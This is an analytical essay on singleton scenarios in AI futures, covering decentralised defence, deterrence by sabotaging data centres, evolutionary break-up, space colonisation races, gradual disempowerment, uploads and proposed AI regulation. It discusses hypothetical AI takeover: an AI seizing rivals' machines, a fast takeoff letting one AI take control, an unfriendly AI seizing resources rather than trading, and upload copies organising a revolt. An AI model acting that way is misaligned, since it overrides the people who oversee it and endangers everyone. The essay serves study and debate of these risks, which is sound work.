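Peterson and colleagues expected this to create "an effective monopoly of force", so groups in their decentralised alternative would lose much of the independence it was meant to protect. It would have no ruler, but no group could opt out of its rules. Whether it would be a singleton depends on whether it could do anything beyond stopping aggression.

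The shield would also have to go up everywhere at once. Engineers can simulate nanotechnology long before they can build it, which gives rivals time to design a common defence. But simulation also lets each side see that the other may soon have a decisive weapon. Suppose a country would lose 10 units by striking first and 100 by being struck first. It then has reason to strike if it thinks the other side is more than 10% likely to do so. As one side grows more afraid, the other has more reason to expect an attack, even if neither wants a war. Peterson and colleagues wrote that they saw "no simple answer".

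About AI, they argued instead that civilization is already a superintelligence, because it can solve far more problems than any individual. It has no single goal, but people mostly deal with one another voluntarily, which tends to move the world in directions that benefit them. Companies and states are superintelligences too, and civilization has survived their rivalry. They concluded that adding AIs to this system would be safer than replacing it with a perfect dictator. They compared the task to writing the American Constitution, whose designers tried to avoid tyranny rather than to create the best possible government.

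The comparison with companies is weak, because every company has so far depended on people who can refuse orders, leak secrets or resign. A company also can't copy its best employee a million times overnight. The comparison with the Constitution is better, because avoiding the worst outcomes doesn't require anyone to settle what humanity ultimately wants, which is an advantage over Friendly AI.

Peterson and colleagues accepted that a sudden takeoff was more likely than a slow one. They argued that if people could choose the first AI's goals, they could also spread its abilities among many independent AIs instead of letting it take over. This doesn't quite follow, because one team could choose an AI's goals by itself, but spreading the AI's abilities would require that team to give up its lead and other groups to have enough computers to use what they received. The builders would still have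 to make each AI reliably non-coercive, though this may be easier than giving one AI a complete set of human values.

The plan also depends on secure computers, since a clever AI could otherwise take over its rivals' machines. Defenders have an unusual advantage here. If a program is proven to be free of a certain kind of flaw, even a superintelligence can't find one. But the proof holds only if its assumptions do, and a manufacturer might have hidden a back door in the chip. Peterson and colleagues described hardware that would make such tampering much harder to hide, but it would run at least ten times slower, and they thought the software industry would reject a security measure that reduced performance by even 3%.

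Peterson and colleagues put some hope in blockchains, shared records that many computers maintain together. In 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in the DAO, an investment fund run by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, and diverted about $60 million worth of Ethereum's currency. Anyone could see the theft, and most users adopted new software that created a version of the record without it. Peterson and colleagues cite this as a failure and a terrible precedent, because a majority had overruled the code. But it worked as a joint defence, largely because the fund's own rules kept the thief from withdrawing the money for several weeks. Users would not have had that time against an aggressor who could immediately use what it captured.

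Peace among AIs might still leave humans with nothing to live on, since an economy of AIs may not need human skills. Peterson and colleagues therefore borrowed Drexler's "Inheritance Day", on which everyone alive would receive an equal share of the unclaimed resources of space. Yudkowsky's Sysop would divide the Solar System in much the same way, but under Inheritance Day owners would rely on a shield to protect their shares and could sell them. Because owners could sell, Peterson and colleagues wanted to release most of each share gradually, so that nobody could lose everything through an early mistake.

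### Defence first, or deterrence

All these plans assume that some defence exists. Nielsen (2024) asks in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* whether science will discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions with which a small group could do catastrophic damage to humanity. He thinks it probably will, and that superintelligence would speed up the discovery. Whether a recipe is ruinous can depend on the order in which things are invented. For example, a missile that threatens a defenceless country may be harmless to one that already has a shield. But Nielsen also describes "dominant" recipes, which are extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. An easily made form of grey goo might be one. The only protection would be to keep people from discovering it, which would be especially difficult in a world of many independent powers.

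Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed in November 2023 that people should deliberately develop defensive technologies faster than offensive ones. He called this "d/acc", for defensive or decentralised acceleration, and argued for it again in January 2025. His examples include cleaner indoor air, faster vaccines and software with mathematical proofs of security. Some of these defences work without anyone having to detect an aggressor. An air filter is already running when an attack begins, and it removes a virus whether or not anyone knows who released it. The strategy fits Sandberg's society well because it makes large disasters rarer without putting anyone in charge. But it fails against a dominant recipe and doesn't help the victims of a hell polis.

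Deterrence between AI powers works in almost the opposite way. In their 2025 strategy paper, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". If one state seems close to dominating the world through AI, its rivals sabotage its AI project, first with covert cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres. Intelligence agencies have to detect the project and rival states have to stop it before it succeeds, so the plan could work if the takeoff lasted many months but not if it lasted an hour.

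Nuclear deterrence relies on both sides usually being able to tell whether someone has launched a missile. The threat from AI research is harder to judge because the research advances gradually, and the same data centre can serve hospital patients or train a system meant for conquest. A state could therefore attack because of a false alarm, or wait for better evidence until it was too late.

Sabotage also requires attack to be easier than defence, at least against data centres. If defensive technology made them invulnerable, nobody could stop the leader. So Buterin's strategy is compatible with deterrence only if defences protect people well but leave data centres exposed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people. But that works only while a dangerous project needs a building large enough to find. If the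 computing power needed to build a superintelligence keeps falling, as Yudkowsky expected, some projects will eventually be small enough to hide.

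## Would competition and evolution break up a singleton?

A singleton lasts only if it stays in one piece, and Eugen Leitl didn't think it could. He expected the future to belong to beings that reproduce, vary and compete, as living things always have. If he was right, it hardly matters who wins the race to form a singleton, because the winner will break up into competitors.

Natural selection occurs whenever things produce copies that resemble them, the copies differ from one another, and those differences affect how many further copies are made. Uploads, computer programs and space colonies could all meet these conditions. A singleton could stop evolution by making perfect copies or by deciding who may reproduce. The dispute was over whether it could do so indefinitely.

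### The argument of 1998

In late 1998 Yudkowsky wrote on the Extropians list that goals converge at high levels of intelligence, "just like pictures of the truth". Leitl asked whether Yudkowsky meant that evolution would stop after the singularity. Yudkowsky decided that their assumptions were incompatible and listed the two sets side by side.

As Yudkowsky read him, Leitl expected many entities with conflicting goals, some of which would try to consume others. Leitl also thought that evolution was nearly always the best way to produce something robust, and that designed systems were fragile because the failure of one part could destroy the whole. Yudkowsky believed that morality was an objective part of reality, so superintelligences would all discover the same goals and have nothing to compete over. He agreed that human designs were fragile, but he thought this was because human designers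 can attend to only one thing at a time.

He added that every singularity might look the same from outside. If the best way to gain computing power is to expand at the speed of light, or to dive into a black hole, every superintelligence will do it, so selection will have no differences between them to act on.

Leitl replied that uniformity was dangerous. Sooner or later, part of some clone would "grow frisky" and spread through a civilization of identical minds like a brush fire. Yudkowsky accepted that pure error would eventually produce a greedy program somewhere in a large enough computer. But he argued that the complexity of such accidents grows only with the logarithm of computing power, so the defences need to grow only at that rate. He gave no derivation, but there is a simple one. Finding a particular program of *n* bits by blind chance takes about 2ⁿ tries, so doubling the computing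 power adds only one bit to the length of program that chance can find. Even 10³⁰ tries will find one of only about 100 bits, the equivalent of about 12 characters of text.

This is right about programs that arise from noise, but a civilization of software would be full of working programs that already copy themselves, and an error would only have to break the controls on one of them. Cancer starts this way, since every cell already has the machinery for dividing. Even so, there is some support for Yudkowsky in how cancer varies between species. Elephants have far more cells than humans but don't get more cancer, perhaps partly because they have about twenty copies of a tumour-suppressing gene, while humans have one. Large systems can evolve better defences, and a superintelligence could presumably design them.

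His other premise, that goals converge, did not last. On 6 December 1998 Bostrom told Yudkowsky that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. He thought a superintelligence might recognise good and bad without caring about the difference, so he wanted its builders to give it strong moral drives. Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer", because the builders might choose the wrong values. He wanted the AI to seek correct answers instead, though he admitted he could only hope it would find them.

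He later gave up the idea. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he wrote that his younger self had unknowingly assumed that a logic able to compel any mind was the same thing as what humans mean by "right". Without that assumption, two superintelligences can understand each other perfectly and still want different things. Leitl's competitors then become possible again, unless one power stops them from arising.

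### One mind or one purpose?

In May 2002 Leitl returned to the subject on the Extropians list. He granted that the site where a singularity began would have such a technological lead that it "completely rules the place", but he thought it would contain a population, not an individual. He wrote that "singleton scenarios are unphysical" and that anyone who wanted a friendly outcome would have to "slay Darwin" and then keep evolution from returning. He thought a few singletons might hold together for a while, but they would stagnate. In the longer run, he pictured mature star systems as a food web that had incorporated every atom.

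Part of his case rests on the speed of light. Signals take roughly ten milliseconds to cross a human brain. For a mind a million times faster, the equivalent delay is ten nanoseconds, in which light travels three metres. If such a mind covered the whole Earth, a message from the far side would seem to take most of a day, and one from Neptune about 450 years. Anything that thinks this fast and fills the Solar System will therefore be many minds in practice.

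Many minds can still serve one purpose, though. In September 2000, Yudkowsky compared a Sysop's motives to the laws of arithmetic and accused Leitl of confusing "computational architecture" with coherence of motive. The distinction is sound, and Bostrom's definition of a singleton depends on it. The comparison with arithmetic is weaker. When two computers disagree about a sum, at least one is wrong, and checking the sum will expose the error. But if two parts of a Sysop develop different goals, neither has made an error that the other can demonstrate. Yudkowsky could treat goals like sums in 2000 because he still thought morality was objective.

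Without that belief, a singleton has to copy its goals accurately. Random copying errors are easy to catch. If each copy carries a 100-bit checksum, a number calculated from the rest of its data, a randomly damaged copy has about one chance in 10³⁰ of passing the check. Even if every star in the galaxy received a million copies, an undetected error would be very unlikely. Living things have nothing nearly as reliable, so Leitl's biological examples overstate the danger from mutation. But a checksum protects only data that stays the same, so it can't show whether a mind that has to change as it learns still has its original goals.

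Lee Corbin, another subscriber, took a position between the two. If a network of machines made the breakthrough, Corbin expected it to stay whole at first. Perhaps days later, once it had turned the matter around it into computers, it might split into separate entities a centimetre or more across.

Farther away, Leitl expected wave after wave of colonists, like the plants and animals that return to land after a volcanic eruption. Dai doubted this because earlier settlers would have the defender's advantage. Corbin added that travellers carry little mass to think with and, near the speed of light, experience less time than the settlers ahead. He therefore expected only one wave of ships, with later influence from Earth coming as signals that carried "deadly algorithms". Settlers couldn't simply ignore these, because neighbours who dared to run the useful ones would get ahead. A singleton could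 therefore lose a colony without any ship arriving, if the colony ran a program that changed its goals.

### Burning the cosmic commons

Four years before Dai and Corbin discussed who would keep a star system, Hanson had worked out what kind of colonist would reach one first. He sent his paper, *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, to the Extropians mailing list in March 1998, and its members argued about it for weeks. Hanson (1998) complained that astronomers relied on their intuitions about how advanced civilizations would behave. Some thought life fills every niche, while others thought only peaceful societies last long enough to travel. He tried to replace these intuitions with a model from economics.

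In the model, "seeds" fly to "oases", such as stars, and grow into colonies that launch more seeds. Hanson assumes that whoever lands first owns the oasis, since nobody can enforce a claim to one that no ship has reached. He also assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on their values, that technology has stopped improving, and that the process has run long enough for selection to work. He does not need to assume that anyone wants speed for its own sake.

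A simplified version shows how selection produces it. Suppose seeds fly at half the speed of light, half of them die in every light-year, and a colony's resources double every two years. One seed in 1,024 survives a trip of ten light-years. A colony that starts with enough resources for one seed therefore needs ten doublings, or 20 years, before it can send enough seeds to expect one to survive. The flight takes another 20 years, so the lineage advances ten light-years every 40 years, a quarter of the speed of light.

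If the colonists leave sooner, too few seeds survive and the lineage dies out. If they stay longer, they have more surviving descendants, but those descendants land behind those of colonists who left on time. At the very front, each colony therefore has just one successor on average, so the great growth at the oases only makes up for the losses between them.

The table compares these colonists with two lineages that also devote some of their resources to living well. The last column gives the volume each would reach in the same time if it had space to itself.

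| What the colonists do | Years per light-year | Average speed (share of light speed) | Volume reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put everything into seeds | 4 | 25% | 100% |
| Use up half their resources once before each launch | 4.2 | 24% | 86% |
| Grow at half the rate all the time | 6 | 17% | 30% |

Even the second lineage falls steadily behind. After a million years, the front is 250,000 light-years from home and these colonists are about 12,000 light-years behind it, so others have already reached every place they come to.

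The same logic makes tougher seeds extremely valuable. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a flight, halving the death rate per light-year raises the odds to one in a million, and halving it again raises them to about one in a thousand. Hanson concludes that a trillion plain seeds are worth as much as a million seeds that are twice as tough, or a thousand that are four times as tough. A lineage at the front would put most of its resources into such improvements.

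Some colonists fall behind by accident, but they inherit their ancestors' preferences and hurry to catch up. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks. The colonists use only what supports fast growth, because a project like enclosing a star yields its benefits too slowly. They leave behind a quiet region full of unused resources, with a few untouched oases.

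Hanson thought that this might describe our own neighbourhood. A survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun had found that the matter around each star intercepted less than 1% of its light. If a wave had passed long ago, astronomers should eventually find its front somewhere far away, a local shortage of whatever supports fast growth, and perhaps some rubbish. But he acknowledged that nothing in the sky is puzzling if civilizations that colonize space are extremely rare. The survey fits that explanation just as well, so it isn't evidence that a wave passed.

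Colonists who foresaw the waste might try to agree on a slower pace. Dai suggested other colonists in the same area could enforce the agreement. Hanson replied that catching those who slip ahead gets exponentially harder as their lead grows, because the colonists at the front are already moving as fast as anyone can sustain. Whole regions would also fear falling behind their neighbours. Dai wondered whether that pressure would apply only at the borders and leave the interiors nearly untouched. Hanson doubted the interiors would stay that way for long, but said somebody would have to work out a model.

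Leitl objected that mutated "squatters" would soon follow the pioneers at the front and settle on what they had left. Hanson found this plausible, though he had not modelled it and wasn't sure how much such beings would mutate. The paper names slower waves with different preferences as its most serious omission. These waves matter to anyone who hopes that something good could survive a race, because most of the resources are slow to exploit, and patient colonists could still use them if the first wave did not defend them.

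Selection also needs many generations. Leitl wrote in June 2002 that it would take a while to breed the fastest replicators, since light ones suit short hops and heavy ones suit long hops. *Space races*, a later paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists make short trips, which gives evolution time to act. Crossing the galaxy takes about 10,000 generations in hops of ten light-years, but only ten in hops of 10,000 light-years. *Space races* also warns that internal competition might push colonists away from a plan that relies on such long trips.

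Hanson's model assumes that there is no singleton, so it doesn't show that one would break up. It does show that a singleton would have to control every launch from the Solar System before any independent seeds left. With that control, it could send only seeds that obeyed it, but it might never catch a few independent seeds that had already left.

### What competition might eliminate

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom examined how such selection could affect the things people value, whether or not anyone leaves the Solar System. He argued against the comfortable view that evolution leads somewhere good because it has led from bacteria to us, and described two ways it might go wrong.

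In the first, uploads buy and sell parts of minds. An upload that is bad at mathematics rents a module that is good at it, much as a company hires an accountant. Uploads that rent the best modules do better than those that do their own thinking, so uploads rent more and more. Eventually only specialised modules remain, trading with one another. This economy could be enormously productive, but perhaps none of the modules would be conscious, and then nobody would enjoy what they produced.

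In the second scenario, the competitors may still be conscious, but they no longer play. People spend a lot of time on music, jokes, sport and romance. Bostrom suggested that evolution may have favoured some of these activities because they are hard to fake and so show others how healthy or clever someone is. If a future employer or partner could inspect a mind directly, nobody would need to display these qualities. Minds that did nothing but work would then have an advantage over those he called "eudaemonic", which use some of their resources to live well.

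Nobody knows whether either would happen. If consciousness is part of the most efficient way to do some kinds of thinking, competition will preserve it. The second story also depends on what enjoyment costs. Suppose the workers' wealth grows by 10% a year, while people who enjoy themselves spend enough to hold their growth to 8%. If both start with equal wealth, the workers will be more than 90 million times as rich after a thousand years. But patient people with modest tastes would not disappear if they spent a fixed amount each year. Someone with a million dollars that grows at 10% could spend $20,000 every year forever and end up only 20% poorer than a worker who spent nothing.

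This reply depends on secure property. It fails if the workers can use their lead to take everything, or if the race is for oases that only the first to arrive can have.

Bostrom proposed changing which minds selection favours. An authority could forbid certain kinds of mind, or tax those that only work and subsidise those that also enjoy life. In the example above, a yearly levy of a little under 2% of the workers' wealth would cancel their advantage. A country that tried this alone would lose ground to countries that didn't, so the authority has to cover everyone, which makes it a singleton. It also has to act before the workers are rich enough to block the tax, and it must have no outside rival, such as an alien civilization without the tax.

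Blocking assaults, the Sysop's original task, would not prevent either of Bostrom's scenarios, because every trade in them is voluntary. To prevent them, a singleton would have to interfere with peaceful people who had merely chosen to work all the time.

### Hanson against the singleton

Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky took Hanson's work as a reason to want a singleton. He cited *Burning the Cosmic Commons* in his 2008 debate with Hanson, and called the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent" to him. Its inhabitants would use up most of the universe seizing and defending resources, and nobody could stop a sadist from torturing captive minds. If no AI could improve itself fast enough to take control, he hoped that uploads would set up an operating system under majority vote.

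Hanson was much less willing to draw that conclusion. He had written that the future depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, so he did not regard the wildfire as inevitable. He told Yudkowsky that people might well want a singleton if they could choose the kind, but he worried about the war that creating one might require.

He argued that people can describe any new technology as a war that one side will win completely. If a powerful group believes this, it stops sharing and cooperating, its rivals have to do the same, and the belief comes true. Everyone else would see an AI project that announced a plan to take over the world as an enemy, even if its AI could not do it. Yudkowsky replied that he had not attacked anyone and that he cooperated with the world whenever he went shopping.

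Yudkowsky answered the argument itself by distinguishing three kinds of technology. With the first, no one pulls far ahead even if nobody shares. With the second, one group wins if everyone keeps secrets, but nobody wins if they share. With the third, a single discovery lets one group take over even if everyone had shared until then. Fear of a war can cause one only with the second kind. He put nanotechnology in the second group but thought AI belonged in the third. An unfriendly AI would not trade for 10 units of what it wanted if it could seize 1,000.

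Hanson agreed that, if all this were true, the only reasonable plan would be to build a friendly AI first. But he found it hard to believe that an AI's abilities could double in an hour, when nothing in earlier history had grown nearly that fast. A takeover would require the AI's growth time to be much shorter than both one team's lead over another and the time others needed to react.

He also expected growth to depend on a whole economy. In his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky", he argued that people overrate self-sufficiency because their ancestors lived in small tribes. Isolated groups do become more capable, but groups that trade become more capable still. Yudkowsky pointed out that an ordinary computer did its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialists. That was a fair point in 2008, but people now use the strongest AI models through distant data centres full of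 specialised chips, and making those chips takes suppliers in many countries.

Interdependence of this kind makes it harder for one project to break away, but it doesn't rule out a singleton that includes the suppliers. Hanson expected people to stay rich by owning the companies that employed uploaded workers. Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts for the debate, answered that this would work only if the uploads were reliably obedient, and that a government with an obedient army of uploads could disarm everyone else, making a singleton possible.

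### Could any agent hold together?

Hanson doubted that one project could take over. Wolf Tivy's essay *God Hates Singletons* (Palladium, December 2023) argues that taking over would destroy the winner. Tivy accepts that AI may improve itself until it far exceeds human civilization, but he thinks no agent can stay unified without an outside enemy, so the resulting AIs would live by the law of the jungle.

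The first of his two main reasons is that a successful set of values changes the world until the values no longer fit. Americans in the eighteenth century had a clear idea of liberty, he writes, but the society they built has made it ambiguous. People cope by letting their values shift. A superintelligence that transformed the world quickly would face a far more extreme version of this problem, and if its values shifted, it would stop being the guardian its makers intended.

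The second reason is internal politics. A large agent has to divide its work among parts and try out rival plans that it can't compare in advance. Each part or plan needs resources and so acquires an interest in its own survival. The parts cooperate while there is an enemy, but afterwards each tries to gain independence. Sooner or later they fight, and the war eliminates any values that don't help to win it.

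Tivy tends to conflate these two failures. A singleton whose values drift is still a singleton, as a country remains one country after it rewrites its constitution. Drift would be a disaster for the builders of a Friendly AI, but only the second failure would bring back Leitl's competing populations.

The historical evidence for the second argument is mixed. For more than two centuries after 1638, Japan had almost no foreign threat and no major civil war. The shoguns held the regional lords' families hostage in the capital and made the lords spend much of their own time there. The regime fell only after American warships arrived in 1853, and it fell within fifteen years. Under Tivy's theory, the lack of an enemy should have divided the country before then. The theory does get some support from the fact that some of the domains that overthrew the regime had resented it since its founding.

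Tivy also makes a mathematical argument. Yudkowsky's institute spent years looking for an AI design that would provably keep its goals, and Tivy argues that the search failed because no such design is possible. One obstacle was Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Suppose an AI acts only on what it can prove, and is building a successor that reasons by the same rules. To trust the successor completely, it must prove that everything those rules can prove is true. No consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself. The AI could give the successor slightly weaker rules, but then each generation would reason by weaker rules than the last.

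This rules out only one kind of guarantee, so a singleton could still be stable. Mathematicians can't prove from within arithmetic that arithmetic is consistent, but it still works reliably. An AI could likewise rely on very strong evidence instead of proof. Tivy is also too pessimistic about cooperation between programs that can read each other's code. In 2014 a group that included Yudkowsky used Löb's theorem to prove that two simple programs will cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it can prove that the other will. Because real minds are vastly more complicated, this result doesn't show that the parts of a superintelligence would cooperate, and Tivy's mathematics doesn't settle the question either.

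Tivy finds his conclusion almost comforting. He regards nature, or God, as the source of everything people value, and thinks war, death and politics prevent any usurper from replacing it. He also expects that AI, if it works, will cause human extinction, and he hopes our successors will inherit whatever in us was worth keeping. A reader can accept his doubts about singletons without sharing this hope. If human kindness evolved because it was useful to our ancestors, evolution need not preserve it among beings for whom it isn't useful.

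### Losing control without a takeover

Competition could displace people even if no mind rebels and no colony leaves. In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The threat of strikes, desertion or revolt limits how badly a government can treat its people, even where there are no elections.

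If AI can do all this work more cheaply, the restraint weakens. A company that keeps humans in charge of decisions loses business to one that doesn't. A state that gets its revenue from AI companies has less reason to listen to citizens, as is already true of many states that live on oil. The changes also reinforce one another, since a company that no longer needs people can lobby a government that no longer needs them either. Each step may look sensible to those who take it. Kulveit and colleagues feared that people could permanently lose their influence this way, and perhaps their lives, without any AI planning it.

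Here selection acts on institutions, so the defences against mutated programs would not help. Even if every AI did exactly what its owner asked, the companies and states that asked for the most competitive behaviour would grow at the expense of the others.

Paul Christiano suggested a possible answer in 2019. If an AI can gain influence by some strategy, people with equally capable and trustworthy AIs can copy the strategy and keep their share of influence. Someone who knows nothing about business could have an AI invest their savings as well as any company invests its own. The AI could also warn them when a law or a contract threatened their position. As with Bostrom's eudaemonic minds, people who spent only a small part of a fast-growing fortune would lose little of their share.

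This works for people who own something, as long as the state protects their property. Someone whose only asset is their labour has no share to preserve. Owners would also depend on a government that no longer needed their taxes, work or consent. Christiano listed several ways his assumption could fail, including that AI might be better at pursuing simple goals than what people really want.

A singleton could end the competition that drives this process, for example by guaranteeing everyone an income that no company or state could take away. But it wouldn't need people's labour either, and it would have no rivals they could turn to. People would have even less bargaining power than under competing governments, and how they fared would depend on the singleton's goals.

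## Could the transition be slowed so that no single system decides?

Supporters and opponents of a singleton mostly assumed that somebody would build a superintelligence as soon as it became possible. A few people questioned this. They thought that if governments could hold AI back long enough, people might be able to prepare for it, and the first machine to arrive would not determine everyone's future.

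### Relinquishment

Bill Joy, a scientist at Sun Microsystems, wanted to stop the most dangerous work altogether. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned about self-replicating technologies in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. He expected computers powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030.

He reached his proposal by ruling out the alternatives. Moving into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow the colonists. A shield of Drexler's kind might attack the biosphere, much as an immune system can attack its own body. That left "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

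His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for anyone else. The United States had realised that such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy. An international ban followed in 1972, but the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built a huge weapons programme. The treaty had no inspectors who might have found the programme, and it still has none.

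Joy accepted that compliance would be even harder to verify for the new technologies than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear tests leave radioactivity that other countries can measure, and governments could keep weapons research in national laboratories. Companies were developing the new technologies for profit, so inspectors would have to examine ordinary businesses worldwide, which would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations.

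Enforcing a ban like this might require something close to the power the ban was meant to prevent. An agency that could find and stop a forbidden project in any country would have much of the control that Bostrom attributes to a singleton. Without such an agency, the ban would depend on every country's continued consent.

### Uploads before AI

Eugen Leitl, the chemist who called absolute enforcement evil, wanted only a temporary ban on self-improving AI. In March 2002 he wrote that AI was inevitable in the long run, but he opposed building a self-improving one while most people were still slow biological beings who depended on a single vulnerable planet.

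A subscriber asked for details, and two days later Leitl posted a list of proposals. Nobody should build an AI smarter than a chimpanzee or a dog until people were ready. Researchers who bred programs by artificial evolution should keep them on computers with no network connection and wipe the machines before reusing them. Somebody should track AI researchers and the sale of large computer clusters. Programmers should make the internet much harder to break into, so that an escaped AI could seize less hardware. Meanwhile, scientists should push ahead with uploading and with self-replicating machines in space. The first few uploads would act as regulators during an "Introdus", the word in Egan's *Diaspora* for a mass migration into software. Once as many people as possible were safe, the restrictions would end.

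Leitl used "ready" to mean between a few million and a billion uploads, preferably away from the Earth. Samantha Atkins objected that freedom was more important than tracking everyone who seemed a little scary. He replied that governments already regulated recombinant DNA research and the research still made progress. But he had admitted that he didn't like half of his own list.

In June Yudkowsky described a more specific plan, which he said Leitl had outlined in an online chat. A small group of uploads would put off making themselves more intelligent. They would scan a few million people, suspend them, distribute them around the Solar System and then "remove all the brakes". All of this had to happen before anyone built an AI. The day before, Yudkowsky had said that there would be five uploads and that they would upload the others by force.

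Leitl called it an "ad hoc scenario", too idiotic to put up for general discussion, and asked Yudkowsky to drop the word "forcibly". According to Yudkowsky, he had said it was only a sample. Leitl then said he had no specific scenario, which Yudkowsky took to mean that Leitl had no solution.

The plan was closer to Leitl's own posts than this suggests, since his March list had the same small group, mass uploading and release of the brakes. In May 2001 he had also considered using force on people who refused to upload. He wondered whether to respect their wishes, though they would probably die, or to upload them anyway and give them a day or two to decide whether to end their lives. He called it a tough choice and did not choose between the two.

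The plan also relied heavily on trust in five people, each of whom would know that whoever enhanced themselves first might be able to overrule the other four. If each had an independent 10% chance of giving in to that temptation, the chance that all five would resist would be only about 59%.

### An economy of copies

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) had described a world in which uploads came first without anyone holding AI back. Hanson assumed that designing an intelligent machine might be one of the hardest problems people ever faced. Making an upload might be easier, much as a programmer can move software to a new computer without understanding it, as long as they understand the language it is written in. Scientists would need a good model of small parts of the brain, such as cells and synapses, and a way to record how they are connected, but they wouldn't need to know how the whole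 produces thought.

The biggest economic change would come from uploads' ability to copy themselves. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who will agree to a copy if the copy would find its life worth living. Suppose it costs $10,000 a year to run an upload and another $5,000 to repay the loan for its hardware. If one good lawyer is content to live on that, she can keep making copies until the pay for contract law falls to about $15,000. This is true even if every other lawyer refuses to work for less than $100,000, because her copies can do all the work.

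Total wealth would still rise, so people with shares could live on them. If voters demanded protection, Hanson wanted governments to tax uploads and compensate the losers instead of banning copying.

Nobody would rule this world, but Hanson thought that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might take almost all the jobs. He doubted that they would seize power. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, he wrote, but they don't, partly because the two groups live together and have friends in common. He therefore wanted uploads to live and work among everyone else. But a million copies of one person share most of their memories and may trust each other completely, so they could organise a revolt much more easily than short people, who have no common plan.

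Hanson opposed any delay because computers would keep improving while politicians held uploading back. The first uploads would then be faster and cheaper to copy, so they would have a larger lead over latecomers and the change would be more sudden. The same reasoning counts against Leitl's ban on AI, since a seed AI that started after 30 more years of hardware progress would have far more computing power to use. Leitl himself had given unused computing power as a reason to fear an explosive start.

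### Which was easier?

Yudkowsky thought that uploads had almost no chance of arriving first. He asked how a world could have enough computing power to upload millions of people without anyone building an AI on computers "just lying around in the basement". This did little to undermine Leitl's position, because Leitl had said in the same message of May 2001 that AI was probably easier. An upload has to simulate neurons in detail, whereas an AI can be designed to suit its hardware and may run many orders of magnitude more efficiently. Leitl wanted to slow AI down because he expected it to arrive before uploads otherwise.

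They were both right about the order. AI systems now write software and prove mathematical theorems, but nobody has emulated even a worm faithfully. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) found complete wiring diagrams only for very small animals such as the worm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly. In mice and humans, researchers had mapped about one cubic millimetre of cortex down to single synapses. That is roughly a millionth of a human brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of the neurons in the human sample. No one had recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*, which presents a complete map of the male fruit fly's brain, says that modelling the human brain remains out of reach.

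Emulating a brain also takes more than a wiring diagram. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) explains that most attempts so far keep the strengths of the connections fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it can't learn or form new memories. To model learning, scientists need to know how each kind of synapse changes over hours and days. The methods that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can look at the same synapse twice.

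The memo estimates that scanning one human brain would occupy 16,000 microscopes for a year, assuming faster equipment than anyone has yet combined for the purpose. At that rate, scanning a million people would take the same microscopes a million years, although Leitl expected nanotechnology to automate the work. Running one emulation would take at least 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, introduced in 2022, and cost at least $20,000 an hour.

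Hanson thought uploading would have an advantage over AI because it didn't require people to understand intelligence. That premise failed because modern AI doesn't require it either. Developers train their models on huge amounts of data instead of writing out the rules of thought, and they don't have to dissect a brain.

Nobody tried Leitl's policy, so the result doesn't show that it would have failed. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. But the result does show how long his policy would have to stay in force. Max Schons, a co-author of the report, has guessed that the first human emulation could come in the late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later. If a worldwide ban on advanced AI had a 3% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about an even chance of surviving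 until the late 2040s and about a one-in-nine chance of surviving until the late 2090s.

### Permission, with inspectors

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, thought that a permanent ban on AI was impossible because people would want what it could give them, and that unregulated AI would almost certainly be unsafe. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he accused the Singularity Institute of ignoring politics. He argued that even if researchers had good intentions, the strongest AIs would run on computers that cost billions of dollars, whose owners would choose the AIs' values. Companies would choose profit, and governments political and military power. He thought only a strong public movement could force them to protect everyone else, through a regulator that monitored AI development. He also accused the institute of contempt for democracy,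 which reminded him of his debates with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

Yudkowsky replied that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger came from accidents. He argued that someone who built an AI to make profits wouldn't end up ruling the world, because the AI would not do what its owner thought they had told it to do. People fighting over an AI's values were therefore fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". Anyone who understood the problem well enough to give an AI any values could give it fair ones. He knew of no guidelines that could make a project safe if its researchers didn't understand enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

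This is a good objection to rules about values, but it depends on skill and fairness going together. A team could learn to control an AI precisely and still use it to serve their employer. Yudkowsky didn't believe anyone who had mastered the art would do something "so small and mean", but he gave little evidence for this view.

He then challenged Hibbard to name one enforceable regulation that would help, which he said no previous advocate had managed to do. Three days later, Hibbard proposed that any machine that learned and could perform more than about 10¹⁵ operations a second would have to start with human happiness as its only goal. Experts in human behaviour would train it to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Under the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. Large chips would stop working in big clusters unless they had an inspection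 certificate, and an international body would coordinate inspections, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. A milder version would license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams.

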